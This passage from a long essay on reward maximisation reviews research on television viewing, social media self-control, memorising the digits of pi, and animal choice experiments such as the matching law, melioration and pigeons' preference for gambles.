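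The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Chadi and Hoffmann estimate that one or two extra hours a week could make up for a third or more of the satisfaction that people lose when they become unemployed, which is hard to believe. Many Germans looked down on television, so some may have under-reported how much more they were watching, which would exaggerate the benefit of each hour. The new channel may also have given people something better to watch during the 20 or so hours a week that they already spent watching. Chadi and Hoffmann found that gaining a second commercial channel brought no further benefit, but few of the people surveyed could receive two.

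These results fit the idea that viewers at least roughly maximise pleasure. When the programmes improved, people watched more and were happier as a result. The study doesn't show that they watched the best possible amount, or that the same would be true of someone who already watches six hours a day.

### Regret, and paying to be stopped

At least four things could explain so much viewing. Television may be a way to rest with very little effort. People may watch out of habit, or because they give too much weight to immediate pleasure. Television may also appeal to an interest in other people that evolved because it was useful to human ancestors, much as sexual desire persists when a couple use contraception.

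| Explanation | Would viewers regret it? | Would they pay to be stopped? |
|---|---|---|
| Low-effort rest | Rarely, if they needed the rest | No |
| Habit | Sometimes, if they notice that they no longer enjoy it | Possibly, to break the habit |
| Too much weight on immediate pleasure | Often, once the costs arrive | Yes, if they foresee the temptation |
| Evolved social interest | Only if they come to miss real company | Not for this reason alone |

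Tiredness from paid work doesn't explain much of the time people spend watching television. If it did, television should take up a larger share of leisure on working days, but the difference in the American survey was small. Full-time workers spent 49 per cent of their leisure watching television on weekdays and 47 per cent at weekends and on holidays. People without jobs spent 54 per cent. Television may still be restful.

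People can keep watching television out of habit after they have stopped enjoying it, and neuroscientists also distinguish wanting something from liking it. But a habit isn't necessarily a mistake. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy showed in 1988 that even an addict could, in theory, be maximising utility, by taking into account how consuming now will change their later desires. Such a person might wish they had different desires but would not want anyone to take away their supply.

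Frey and his colleagues favour the third explanation. Television gives pleasure at the press of a button, and its drawbacks come later. Suppose one more episode tonight brings 3 units of pleasure but takes away 4 units tomorrow, because the viewer will be tired. Economists call people present-biased if they give special weight to whatever happens now. If a present-biased viewer counts anything in the future at 60 per cent of its value, tomorrow's loss shrinks to 2.4, so she watches. A day earlier, both the pleasure and the tiredness were in the future, so she would have counted them as 1.8 and 2.4 and preferred to go to bed. At that point, she would have given up as much as 0.6 units to make sure that she could not watch.

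A viewer with a constant discount factor γ would never pay to be stopped from watching television. If he wants to watch an episode tonight, then yesterday he already wanted to watch it tonight, because an extra day's delay reduces the value he places on the pleasure and on its later drawbacks in the same proportion. He may be very impatient, but his plans don't change when the evening arrives. Paying to be stopped is therefore evidence against maximising return, since no single value of γ can explain both the payment and the temptation.

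Frey and his colleagues cite research in which 40 per cent of American adults and 70 per cent of teenagers said they watched too much television. They also mention people who cancel their cable subscription, lock the set in a cupboard or put an uncomfortable chair in front of it, but their evidence for these measures is only anecdotal. A present-biased viewer who always expects to switch off after one episode would see no reason to buy a lock, so people may have trouble with self-control even if few of them use locks.

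Regret is easier to find. In 2025 Chadi and Hoffmann asked Germans who had had access to commercial television decades earlier whether they would change how they had spent their leisure time. Many said they would, and almost all of those wanted to change how much time they had spent watching television. Most people had no such regret, and some said television had informed or educated them. People may also say they regret watching television partly because they think they should regret it.

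The fourth explanation is the hardest to test. Its basic idea is plausible, since dramas are full of faces, quarrels and love affairs, and paying attention to these would have been useful in a small group whose members depended on one another. In 2002 the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa reported that people who watched certain kinds of programme were more satisfied with their friendships, as if they had more friends. The sociologist Jeremy Freese disputed this the following year. Even if Kanazawa was right, viewers could still be maximising reward, if evolution made human company rewarding and television provides the same reward.

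### Paying people to put down their phones

Experiments with social media have come closer to measuring what people would pay to use it less. In a study published in 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, and users spent some of that time with friends and family and some watching television alone. They became slightly happier, and they used Facebook less after the four weeks ended. Yet before the experiment, a typical user had wanted about $100 to give up Facebook for that long.

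People use Facebook for news and to keep in touch, and they may value these things even if they don't feel happier as a result. This could explain why they demand $100 to give up something that makes them slightly less happy, which otherwise looks like a mistake. Chadi and Hoffmann suggest another possibility, that users felt better after giving up Facebook partly because they were watching more television.

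Two years later, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song published a more direct test of self-control. They gave some smartphone users an app that let them limit their own future use of social media and other tempting apps. People who had it used those apps about 16 per cent less, and on average they were willing to give up a few dollars to keep the limits. A consistent maximiser would not pay for them. The researchers also paid some people to cut their phone use, and these people still used their phones less after the payments stopped, which suggests that habit matters too. The researchers estimated from their model that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use.

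People may also want to be stopped for reasons unrelated to self-control. Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues found that American students wanted to be paid to leave TikTok on their own, but on average would have paid for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave. Many seem to have stayed because their friends were there, which can be a sensible choice for each student even if all of them would prefer that the app didn't exist.

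The 31 per cent figure comes from a model of phone use, so applying it to television would be a guess. Self-control problems could be just as common with television, which is also available at the press of a button, but viewers don't get messages from their friends through a television drama.

### When there is nothing to do

Sometimes the alternative to watching television is doing nothing, which many people find unpleasant. In 2014 the psychologist Timothy Wilson and his colleagues published 11 studies of people left alone with their thoughts for 6 to 15 minutes. In the early studies, about half of the participants rated their enjoyment at or below the middle of the scale. In another study, people at home enjoyed reading, listening to music or using the internet much more than just thinking.

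The best-known study tested whether people would rather do something unpleasant than nothing at all. Participants first felt a mild electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. Each then spent 15 minutes alone in a room with nothing to do but think or press a button to receive the shock again. Of the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid it, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women shocked themselves at least once, including one man who did so 190 times.

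As with the mice in their wheels, Slime Mold Time Mold would need another governor to explain why people who were not hungry, cold or in danger did anything at all. A defender of reward maximisation also has to add something, namely that relief from boredom outweighed the pain of the shock. Some participants may have been curious, although they had already felt the shock once. Most of those who pressed the button did so only a few times, and more than half of the 42 participants never pressed it.

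Christopher Hsee, Adelle Yang and Liangyan Wang (2010) had students fill in a questionnaire and then wait about 15 minutes for the next one. The students could hand in the first questionnaire nearby and sit out the wait, or fill the time by walking to a more distant place and back. They received a chocolate at either place. When both places offered the same kind, 32 per cent of the students walked. When one place offered milk chocolate and the other dark, 59 per cent did. Students liked the two kinds about equally, and the researchers varied which kind was at which place, so the chocolate was hardly worth the walk. The difference between the chocolates seems to have given the students an excuse to do something.

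The students who walked were happier afterwards than those who waited, even when the researchers gave them no choice. If the students had been maximising pleasure, most should have walked whether or not the chocolates differed. Some who stayed may have been right to, because they would have hated the walk even though walkers were happier on average. But that does not easily explain why 59 per cent walked when the chocolates differed and only 32 per cent when they were the same. The walk was the same in both cases, and the different chocolates only gave students an excuse to take it.

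## Memorising the digits of pi

Some people spend their free time on something much harder than walking to collect a chocolate. In 2005 Chao Lu, a student in China, recited the first 67,890 decimal places of pi. He had practised for five hours a day in his last year of college, according to SHINE's *A great memory not as easy as pi*. That is about 1,800 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Almost all of these digits have no practical use. Live Science's *Pi has been calculated to trillions of digits* reports that NASA typically stops at 16 in its most precise calculations.

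Two organisations keep the best-known records. The Pi World Ranking List accepts anyone who recites at least 20 digits before two independent adult witnesses. According to The New Criterion (2015), it requires a further witness, such as an academic or a notary, for 10,000 digits or more. Lu could pause for no more than 15 seconds between digits, so he could not stop to eat or go to the toilet.

Guinness World Records gives the record to Rajveer Meena, who recited 70,000 digits blindfolded. He averaged about two digits a second, taking 9 hours and 27 minutes according to The Hindu's *Youth memorises 70,000 Pi digits, breaks 10-year Guinness record* (2015). Suresh Kumar Sharma recited 30 more digits seven months later, which put him at the top of the Pi World Ranking List, according to DNA India. Akira Haraguchi has recited many more than either, but Guinness had not verified his attempts when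 The Christian Science Monitor's *Sure, a computer can calculate trillions of pi’s decimals* described them.

| Person | Date | Digits | Time | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chao Lu | 2005 | 67,890 | Just over 24 hours | Guinness record until 2015 |
| Akira Haraguchi | October 2006 | 100,000 | Over 16 hours | Witnesses, but not Guinness |
| Rajveer Meena | March 2015 | 70,000 | Nearly 10 hours | Guinness |
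| Suresh Kumar Sharma | October 2015 | 70,030 | 17 hours 14 minutes | Pi World Ranking List |

### How people learn the digits

Most memorisers turn the digits into pictures. Gundersen (2024), in *Engineering Memory*, explains how he learned a hundred digits "on a lark". He gave each pair of digits from 00 to 99 a person, an action and an object. Six digits then make one picture, with the person from the first pair, the action from the second and the object from the third. His picture for 502884 is Albert Einstein (50) twirling (28) a leotard (84). A hundred digits need only 17 pictures. Memorisers often imagine their pictures along a familiar route, such as the rooms of a childhood home, and recall them by walking the route in their minds.

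Lu had one image for each pair of digits and linked the images in stories. *Neural evidence for the use of digit-image mnemonic in a superior memorist* (Yin, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of 72, 44 and 79, which he turned into a penguin sitting in a sailing boat with balloons in her hand. His record contained nearly 34,000 pairs and he had only a hundred images, so each image came up about 340 times on average, and he needed the stories to tell those repetitions apart.

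### Ordinary memories

Lu's memory was unremarkable on a standard test in which people repeat digits shown at a rate of one a second. He managed 8.83 digits on average, compared with 9.27 for people of similar age and education, according to Live Science's *Pi, Anyone?*. When he could set his own pace, he remembered about 20. Hu, Ericsson and colleagues, in *Superior Self-Paced Memorization of Digits in Spite of a Normal Digit Span*, attribute his skill to his technique and thousands of hours of memorisation.

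Yin and colleagues scanned Lu's brain while he memorised short sequences, and compared him with 11 students who had no memory training. Lu showed more activity than the students in areas that the researchers associate with memory for events, which fits his account of making up stories. Each item appeared for only two seconds, though, and at that speed the stories gave him no advantage. With pairs of digits, he made 44 correct judgements about their order and the students averaged 44.9.

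In 2009 Amir Raz and his colleagues described another memoriser, whom they called PI, who knew more than 65,000 digits. He had average intelligence and an average general memory. His memory for faces and everyday events was worse than that of 97 per cent of people, but his working memory, which holds information while a person uses it, was in the top 1 per cent. He may have started with this advantage or gained it through practice. The neuroscientist Eleanor Maguire and her colleagues found in *Routes to remembering* (2003) that competitors at memory championships also have ordinary intellects and brain structures, and that they rely on memory for places.

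Memorising pi therefore seems to be a by-product of abilities that people evolved for other purposes. Remembering places and events was useful long before anyone wrote down a number. These abilities explain how someone can learn the digits, but not why anyone would want to. The desire could also be a by-product, if a taste for mastering difficult things helped human ancestors and persists even when the skill is useless, just as sexual desire persists when people use contraception. None of these studies tested that idea.

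The studies do make it harder to defend the hours of practice as training. Sigala (2015), in *Effects of memory training or task design?*, writes that the exceptional abilities of such experts do not carry over to other kinds of thinking. The studies also suggest that record holders differ from other people mainly in their willingness to practise. Hu told SHINE that many books teach good memory techniques but few people keep trying them. However, the researchers studied only people who had already succeeded, so the results don't show that anyone could match Lu by practising as much as he did.

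### Mastery as a reward

Deci and Ryan's self-determination theory offers an explanation for why people willingly memorise the digits of pi. It holds that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships, and an activity that meets these needs can be rewarding without payment.

Memorising pi suits the need for competence particularly well because every digit is either right or wrong, which makes progress easy to see, and the digits never run out. Kacper Siatkowski, a Polish mathematics student who recited 3,102 digits in 2026, said he had been missing a challenge and had long been interested in pi, according to Digi24's *Un student polonez a memorat un număr record de 3.102 zecimale*.

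Lu's case is harder to explain. He had to fight boredom, and SHINE reports that he suffered insomnia and anxiety, so the practice can't have been very enjoyable. Perhaps he found mastery rewarding enough to make up for this, but we can't infer that just because he carried on. Researchers could signal memorisers at random times during practice and ask how they feel, as Kubey and Csikszentmihalyi did with television viewers. If the memorisers felt bored and incompetent for most of the year, self-determination theory could not easily explain why they continued.

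### Paying people to do puzzles

Another way to study intrinsic reward is to add an outside reward and then take it away. Deci did this in an experiment published in 1971. He gave 24 students a puzzle whose pieces fit together into many shapes. Each student came for three sessions. In the second, half of them received a dollar for each shape they completed. In the middle of every session, Deci left the room for eight minutes, and the students could go on with the puzzle, read magazines or do nothing. He recorded how many seconds they spent on the puzzle while he was away.

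| Group | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in the second session only | 248 | 314 | 199 |
| Never paid | 214 | 206 | 242 |

The students worked on the puzzle for longer when they were paid, as we would expect if they responded to outside reward. But once the payment stopped, they spent less time on the puzzle than they had before they were paid. Deci concluded that the money had weakened their interest. With 12 students in each group, though, the difference could easily have arisen by chance.

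Suppose a student gets 3 units of enjoyment a minute from the puzzle and 2 from a magazine. If money simply adds to the enjoyment, taking the money away should leave the puzzle at 3, and a maximiser should still prefer it to the magazine. A fall in interest means something has changed the 3. Deci and Ryan think payment can make people feel controlled, which reduces their sense of autonomy. The paid students had also done more of the puzzle in the second session, so they may just have had enough of it. A maximiser's reward can depend on what has happened to it, so neither explanation rules out maximisation. But the effect would rule out the simple view that an activity's value is its enjoyment plus whatever somebody pays for it.

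Later researchers disagreed about how common the effect is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the results of 96 experiments and concluded that rewards did not reduce intrinsic motivation overall, though they found a small reduction when people expected a reward just for taking part. Deci, Richard Koestner and Ryan replied in 1999 with an analysis of 128 experiments. They found that expecting a payment or prize modestly reduced the time people later chose to spend on an interesting activity, by about a third of a standard deviation, and that praise increased it by a similar amount. In 2001 Cameron, Pierce and Katherine Banko analysed 145 experiments and accepted that rewards could reduce interest in enjoyable tasks, mainly when the rewards depended little on how well people performed. They also found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks.

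These findings don't settle how payment would affect a pi memoriser. Most of the experiments measured a few minutes of free choice, whereas Lu practised for a year. His fame also depended on how many digits he got right, and the two sides disagree about rewards that depend on performance. Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that these reduced interest too, while Cameron and her colleagues attributed the harm mainly to rewards with little connection to performance. An experimenter could pay amateurs for every hundred digits they learned in one month, then count how many they learned in the next.

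### Records and reputation

The number of digits that people choose to learn suggests that they care about records. In 2026 a Turkish pupil, Bilge Kağan Çetinkaya, recited 5,000 digits of pi. Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye rekorunu kırdı* reports that he had learned about 350 in a week for a school competition, then heard that the national record was 3,600 and spent six months preparing to beat it. Siatkowski decided to compete after seeing that the Polish record was 2,700. People also compete to recite the golden ratio, another number whose digits never end. The record holder recited 5,005 digits in 2025, one more than his predecessor, according to Guinness World Records' *Most decimal places of Phi (golden ratio) memorized*.

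If learning digits were the only reward, people would have no reason to stop just past somebody else's total. A record also brings attention, and because it takes effort to set, it may signal a quality that other people cannot see directly. Since memorisers often have ordinary memories, that quality is probably persistence.

Attention can also help a memoriser earn money. WLRN's *Asia Leads The World In The Feat Of Reciting Thousands Of Pi* (2016) reports that Sharma, who used to sell vegetables, now helps to coach others in memorisation. If his pupils pay him, his year of record-breaking may have been a better investment than more time selling vegetables. This weakens the example as evidence against resource maximisation, although very few memorisers could expect to do so well.

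Status doesn't fully explain why people memorise pi. Lu beat the previous Guinness record of 42,195 digits by more than 25,000, far more than he needed to take the record. Gundersen's hundred digits were nowhere near a record. Other memorisers have mixed motives. Siddharth Sureshh recited 700 digits while juggling three objects, and Guinness World Records' *Most decimal places of Pi recited while juggling three objects* mentions both his passion for mathematics and his wish to join the community of record holders. He may have wanted to join for status or for company, which self-determination theory counts as a need.

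### Effort as part of the appeal

Few people would be proud of knowing 70,000 digits of pi if they could learn them by swallowing a pill. The difficulty seems to be part of what makes the achievement valuable, which counts against the common assumption that people dislike effort and put up with it only for its results.

Neuroscience News' *Humans Avoid Wasted Effort Rather Than Exertion* summarises a 2026 review by Nathalie André, Roy Baumeister and other researchers. They argue that people avoid wasted effort but do not mind effort itself, and that people choose the least effortful option only when the rewards are equal. Ten-month-old babies try harder at a problem after watching an adult persevere, and children of about six smile more after succeeding at a hard task than at an easy one.

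They compare effort to money, a neutral cost that people will pay for something worthwhile. That explains why a person would practise to break a record. It doesn't explain the children's smiles, because effort should add nothing to the pleasure of success if it is neutral. Either effort makes success more valuable, or children learn more about how capable they are from a hard task, which is again an explanation based on competence.

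A 2012 experiment by Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely supports the idea that effort adds value. People who had assembled a plain storage box offered 78 cents on average to keep it, while others offered 48 cents for the same box ready-made. In another experiment, people who were stopped before finishing their boxes valued them less than those who finished. So effort may add value mainly when it succeeds, and for someone memorising pi, every new digit is a small success. An observer could easily mistake the hobby for a waste of time, because they would see the effort as a drawback when the memoriser sees it partly as a benefit.

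### A hobby or a single goal

So far the memorisers look like good evidence against resource maximisation. Lu could have earned a year's wages in the time he spent on pi. The memorisers are also a problem for Slime Mold Time Mold, who say that people find memorising a hundred digits hard because no governor votes for it. Someone who memorises 67,890 digits must have a governor that does, perhaps one for status.

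But a person who spends years memorising more digits also resembles a maximiser with a strange goal. Someone who cared only about knowing as many digits as possible would earn just enough to live on and spend the rest of his time learning them. An observer who expected maximisers to get rich would mistake him for a counterexample.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave calculating the decimals of pi as an example of a goal that a superintelligent machine could have. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought this unlikely, because such a machine would probably end up with a less idiotic goal. In an online discussion of their disagreement, a commenter replied that people already devote their working lives to looking for patterns in pi, proving theorems about it, inventing faster ways to calculate it and building computers to do so. The commenter thought this showed that pi could hold the interest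 of an intelligent mind.

Pi can hold someone's interest without being their only goal. Mathematicians who study pi also eat with their families and go on holiday. Much of what the commenter listed is interesting because it is varied, and a machine whose only goal was to produce more digits would use a theorem only if it helped with that. Another participant objected that it doesn't matter whether people would find the goal interesting, since a machine need not share their tastes. If that is right, human hobbies are poor evidence about machines, whichever side cites them.

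We can distinguish a hobby from the pursuit of a single goal by looking at what a person gives up for it. Suppose a woman gets 5 units of enjoyment from her first hour of practice in a day, 4 from the second and 3 from the third, and 3.5 from each hour with friends. She should practise for two hours and then go out. If an old friend visits and each hour together is worth 4.5, she should practise for only one. Someone who only wanted to memorise as many digits as possible would practise through the visit, unless a break would help him learn more later. The woman may still be maximising her total enjoyment, so her willingness to stop is evidence only against the idea that she is maximising the number of digits she memorises.

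By this standard, Siatkowski clearly has a hobby. He rehearsed for 10 to 20 minutes a day for a few months while studying for a degree, and said afterwards that he was very tired but would consider trying again. Lu gave up far more, but only for a limited time.

A person with a single goal should also look for more means of achieving it. This is easier to see among people who calculate pi than among those who memorise it. In 2025 the technology publisher StorageReview computed 314 trillion digits in 110 days on one server. It had set records of 105 trillion and 202 trillion the year before, and each record needed more storage. But the company cared about more than the number of digits. Live Science reports that such calculations also test hardware and bring fame, and StorageReview invited its rivals to get more digits with less power.

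Of the memorisers, Haraguchi comes closest to being a maximiser. He recited 54,000 digits in September 2004, 68,000 that December, 83,431 the following July and 100,000 in 2006, even though Guinness had not verified his earlier attempts. He stopped at 54,000 because his time in the building ran out, The Japan Times reported, and for his July 2005 attempt he used a hall with no time limit, as someone seeking more means to a goal would. But he also did volunteer work, and the Los Angeles Times' *When It Comes to Pi, Don’t Hold Your Breath* (2006) described him as a mental health counsellor. He told The Japan Times (2005) that reciting pi had fascinated him since he was about 40 but that he began his challenge at 50, a delay we would not expect if he had wanted only to recite more digits.

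## Choice experiments where the reward-maximising answer is known

In a choice experiment, the experimenter specifies the reward beforehand, usually food, water or money, and sets what each option gives, so anyone can compare the subject's choices with the best ones. With Haraguchi, nobody can say exactly what he gained from an hour of practice or what he could have gained by doing something else. A poor choice in an experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against reward maximisation than an evening of television. The comparison assumes that the subject wants nothing else from the session, which is easier to believe of a hungry pigeon in a bare box than of someone watching television at home.

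### The matching law

Animals often divide their choices between two options in proportion to the reward they have received from each. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein expressed this as the matching law:

B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are how many times the animal chooses each option, and R₁ and R₂ are how much reward it gets from each. A pigeon that gets 30 pellets from one key and 10 from another will make about 75 per cent of its pecks on the first. If it pecks 400 times in all, each key yields one pellet for every ten pecks. The law therefore means that both options yield the same reward per choice.

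Whether matching also maximises reward depends on how the options deliver rewards. In many experiments, each option produces a reward after an interval of varying length and holds it until the animal collects it. The animal should spend most of its time at the option that produces rewards faster, but it should sometimes check the other, because a reward is probably waiting there. Kubanek and Snyder (2015) explain in *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff Between Reward Maximization and Demands* that matching earns the most reward possible, or close to it, under these conditions.

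Other options give a reward with a fixed probability at each choice. If one does so 30 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, the best policy is always to choose the first. This policy also satisfies the matching law, because one option receives all the choices and yields all the rewards. An animal that divided its choices three to one, in proportion to these probabilities, would average 0.25 rewards per choice instead of 0.3. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, point out that this habit, known as probability matching, breaks the matching law.

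Matching and maximising predict different choices when one option refills with time and the other gives reward according to how often the animal chooses it. To maximise reward, the animal should work mainly at the second option and collect from the first now and then, because the first refills while the animal is away. Rats and pigeons visit the refilling option too often, until both options yield about the same reward for each minute spent on them. According to *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993), animals in a typical experiment of this kind may lose between a quarter and a third of the available reward. In a variant of the task, however, pigeons settled between matching and maximising.

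### Melioration

Herrnstein explained matching as the result of melioration, which means moving towards whichever option is currently more rewarding. Herrnstein and colleagues imagine someone who can eat free caviar or free hamburgers, and who enjoys caviar less the more of it he has eaten recently. A meliorator eats caviar until he enjoys it no more than a hamburger, whereas a maximiser eats it less often so that he still enjoys it more than a hamburger when he has it.

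Melioration can do much more damage when one choice lowers the value of both options. Let x be the share of an agent's last ten choices that went to option A, and suppose that A pays 4 − 3x and B pays 3 − 3x:

| Share of choices going to A | A pays | B pays | Average per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A always gives 1 more than B, so a meliorator moves towards A until it chooses nothing else, and then earns 1 per choice. An agent that always chooses B earns 3 per choice. The average payoff is x(4 − 3x) + (1 − x)(3 − 3x) = 3 − 2x, so choosing A more often lowers the long-run average. Choosing A once instead of B earns 1 more immediately, but it raises x by 0.1 for the next ten choices, which reduces the payoff from each by 0.3, or 3 in total.

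A reward maximiser would choose A only if it were extremely impatient. Under the return formula from the first section, with one choice per step, A is better only when γ is below about 0.79. If each choice takes five seconds, an agent with γ this low values a reward a minute away at less than 6 per cent of the same reward now.

Sakai and Fukai prove that matching results when an agent tries to maximise its average reward but ignores how its past choices affect the rewards each option gives. In one example, option 1 always gives a reward if the previous choice was option 2 and never does if it was option 1. Option 2 gives a reward 40 per cent of the time after itself and 20 per cent of the time after option 1. An agent that ignores these effects ends up choosing option 1 three-quarters of the time, for an average reward of 0.25 per choice. Choosing option 1 at random a quarter of the time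 would raise the average to 0.45, and alternating between the options would raise it to 0.6. They also show that an agent using the same learning method can reach the maximum if it keeps track of the right facts, which in this example means remembering its last choice.

### The money machine

Herrnstein and colleagues tested whether people meliorate by giving them a "money machine", a computer display with two coin hoppers. Pressing a key made a coin drop from one hopper or the other, and participants kept what they earned, usually about $10 for a session of up to an hour. Depending on the version, the hoppers differed in the value of their coins or in how long a coin took to fall. Each choice also affected later payoffs, as in the example of A and B, but the instructions did not normally mention this. In a typical version, someone who always maximised would earn about 50 per cent more than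 someone who always meliorated.

People came closer to the best policy when the effect of their choices was easier to notice, as when payoffs depended on the last 6 choices rather than the last 20. How the hoppers differed mattered even more. In two versions laid out like the example, people chose the currently better option about 30 per cent of the time when the hoppers differed in coin value, but nearly 80 per cent of the time when they differed in delay. Coin values appeared on the screen as numbers, whereas people had to judge the delays for themselves.

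Participants may also have chosen the quicker coin because they disliked waiting. To test this, the researchers ran a version in which each coin took a cent away, so participants wanted coins to fall as slowly as possible. Choosing the quicker coin each time now helped, because it slowed the machine in the long run. If impatience were the main reason for melioration, people should have done much better in this version. They did only slightly better, and the difference could have been due to chance.

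In the last experiment, the researchers told some participants about the hidden effect. The dispenser that was currently quicker took 2 + 4x seconds to pay a cent and the other took 4 + 4x, where x was the share of recent choices that went to the quicker one. The average wait was therefore 4 + 2x seconds, and the best policy was never to choose the quicker dispenser. One group of 12 got no hint. Another learned that repeated choices might change the speed of both dispensers, and a third learned exactly which dispenser sped them both up and which slowed them down. These formulas also let us estimate what each group's average choices would earn:

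| Hint | Share of choices going to the quicker dispenser | Average wait for a cent | Earnings, compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 5.7 seconds | 70% |
| Medium | 73% | 5.5 seconds | 73% |
| Strong | 40% | 4.8 seconds | 83% |
| (Tossing a coin) | 50% | 5 seconds | 80% |

People who were given no hint would have earned more by tossing a coin. They did poorly because they followed a rule consistently, and several said afterwards that they had tried to pick the shorter delay each time. The most successful person in that group divided his choices about equally and could not state any clear rule.

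The strong hint helped, but only 3 of the 12 people who received it came close to maximising, and two still meliorated. Some participants who went against the hint said that they had not fully believed it, or that the payoffs they saw made them doubt it. Others could state a sensible rule at the end of the session that they had broken on more than a quarter of their later choices. Telling people about the effect roughly halved their use of the quicker dispenser, so ignorance explains much of the shortfall, but not all of it.

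### Rats that listen and gamble

An animal can also lose reward because its senses are imprecise, and it would be unfair to count this as a failure to maximise. In *A rodent paradigm for studying perceptual decisions under asymmetric reward*, Zhu and Erlich (2021) therefore compared each rat with an ideal chooser whose hearing was equally imprecise.

Seven rats learned to hold their noses in a port while a tone played, then to go to one side if the tone was above 8 kilohertz and to the other if it was below. A correct choice earned water. On about half the trials, lights flashed on one side to signal that a correct choice there would earn 5 to 25 times as much water, depending on the rat. If a rat is 75 per cent sure that it heard a high tone, but a correct choice gives 1 drop on the high side and 8 on the low side, choosing high earns 0.75 drops on average and choosing low earns 2. To maximise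 its water, the rat should choose low, even though that side is probably wrong.

The rats shifted towards the flashing side, but on average they earned only 83.2 per cent as much as the ideal chooser. Part of the loss came from lapses, in which a rat chose wrongly even when the tone was easy. Zhu and Erlich estimate from their model that four of the seven rats ignored both the tone and the lights on about half of the trials. One rat earned 75 per cent of the maximum, entirely because of lapses.

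The rest of the loss came from what the researchers call risk aversion. In their model, a typical rat valued 8 drops only about 1.9 times as much as 1 drop. To that rat, the low side in the example would be worth about 0.47 and the high side 0.75, so it would choose the safer high side. If each extra drop is worth less to the rat, it could be maximising its own reward even while getting less water. But this is hard to believe of a thirsty rat that makes many choices in a 90-minute session, because eight 1-drop rewards provide as much water as one 8-drop reward.

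The size and cause of the shortfall are uncertain. The model fitted several rats badly, because the lights changed their choices by about the same amount whether the tone was clear or ambiguous. Zhu and Erlich also analysed only the rats and task settings for which the lights had a reliable effect. Less successful rats might have had a larger shortfall.

### Smaller rewards that come sooner

In a standard test of patience, an animal chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. The small reward might be 2 drops after 1 second and the large one 5 drops after 6 seconds, with a pause after each reward so that every trial lasts 10 seconds. Choosing the small reward doesn't bring the next trial any sooner, so an animal that always waits earns 5 drops every 10 seconds instead of 2. Animals still often take the small reward. Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient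 in a Foraging Task*, note that in such tests a reward often loses half its value to an animal within a few seconds.

One explanation is that animals largely ignore the pause. Without the pause, the small reward would yield 2 drops a second and the large one only 0.83. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* (Kane, Bornstein and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which animals became more patient when a signal marked the length of the pause or a small extra reward came at its end.

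In *A general theory of intertemporal decision-making and the perception of time*, Namboodiri, Mihalas and colleagues (2013) argue that an impatient animal is still maximising its rate of reward, but over too short a period to earn the most in this task. In their theory, an animal remembers its rewards over a limited time, T, and chooses the option with the highest value of (R + r)/(T + t), where R is the reward it got during that time, r is the reward on offer and t is the delay before it arrives. Suppose an animal has been earning half a drop a second. If it remembers only the last 2 seconds, the small reward scores (1 + 2)/(2 + 1), or 1, and the large one scores (1 + 5)/(2 + 6), or 0.75, so it takes the small one. If it remembers the last 30 seconds, the scores are about 0.55 and 0.56, so it waits for the large one. Namboodiri and colleagues argue that a longer memory takes more computation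 and can mislead an animal when its surroundings change.

Kane and colleagues tested rats in a task that was closer to natural foraging. Eight rats pressed a lever for sugar water. Each press gave less than the one before, and the rats could leave for a fresh lever after a delay. To get the most sugar water in the long run, a rat should leave when the next press would give less per second than the rat would average by always switching at the best time. The rats roughly followed this rule, staying longer when a lever started with more sugar water and when the next one took longer to reach. But they always stayed too long, by an average of two to four presses depending on the experiment.

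Staying too long usually reduced a rat's reward only slightly. In one version, a lever gave 90 microlitres on the first press and 8 less on each press after that, and every press and every journey took 12 seconds. It was best to leave after four presses. A rat would get only about 4 per cent less if it pressed six times, and about 7 per cent less if it pressed seven times.

Another result is harder to reconcile with maximising the long-run rate. Kane and colleagues moved 3 seconds of waiting from after the reward to before it, keeping the length of each trial the same. The rats could still earn just as much, but they left more than two presses earlier. A second group left earlier when the researchers lengthened the pause after the reward, so the rats weren't simply ignoring that time. The best explanation in the study was a form of present bias, in which immediate rewards get extra weight.

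Monkeys seem to do better when the task resembles foraging. Blanchard and Hayden gave four monkeys both the standard test and a foraging task, and found them much more patient when deciding whether to leave a patch of food. Equations for the best time to leave predicted these decisions well, but the monkeys' impatience in the standard test did not. That impatience may therefore be due more to the design of the test than to what the monkeys want.

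Researchers disagree about why monkeys underestimate the pause. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* proposes that animals have limited attention, so they track time more precisely before a reward, when they have more control over the outcome. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* objects that animals judge intervals of seconds to minutes quite accurately in other tasks, so a poor sense of time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

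### Pigeons that prefer the jackpot

The psychologist Thomas Zentall and his colleagues gave pigeons a choice between a gamble and a safe option. If a pigeon chose the gamble, 20 per cent of the time it saw a green light and then got 10 pellets, and the other 80 per cent it saw a red light and got nothing. The gamble gave 2 pellets on average. The safe option always gave 3, as *Macphail (1987) Revisited* explains. The pigeons came to prefer the gamble, even though a bird that always chooses it gets a third less food than one that always chooses the safe option.

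In an experiment described in *Gambling-like behavior in pigeons*, pigeons generally chose the option that gave more food when the lights shown after their choice did not predict the outcome. When the lights did predict it, pigeons earned just over half as much food as those whose lights did not. They could not use this information to get more food, because they could not change their choice once a light came on.

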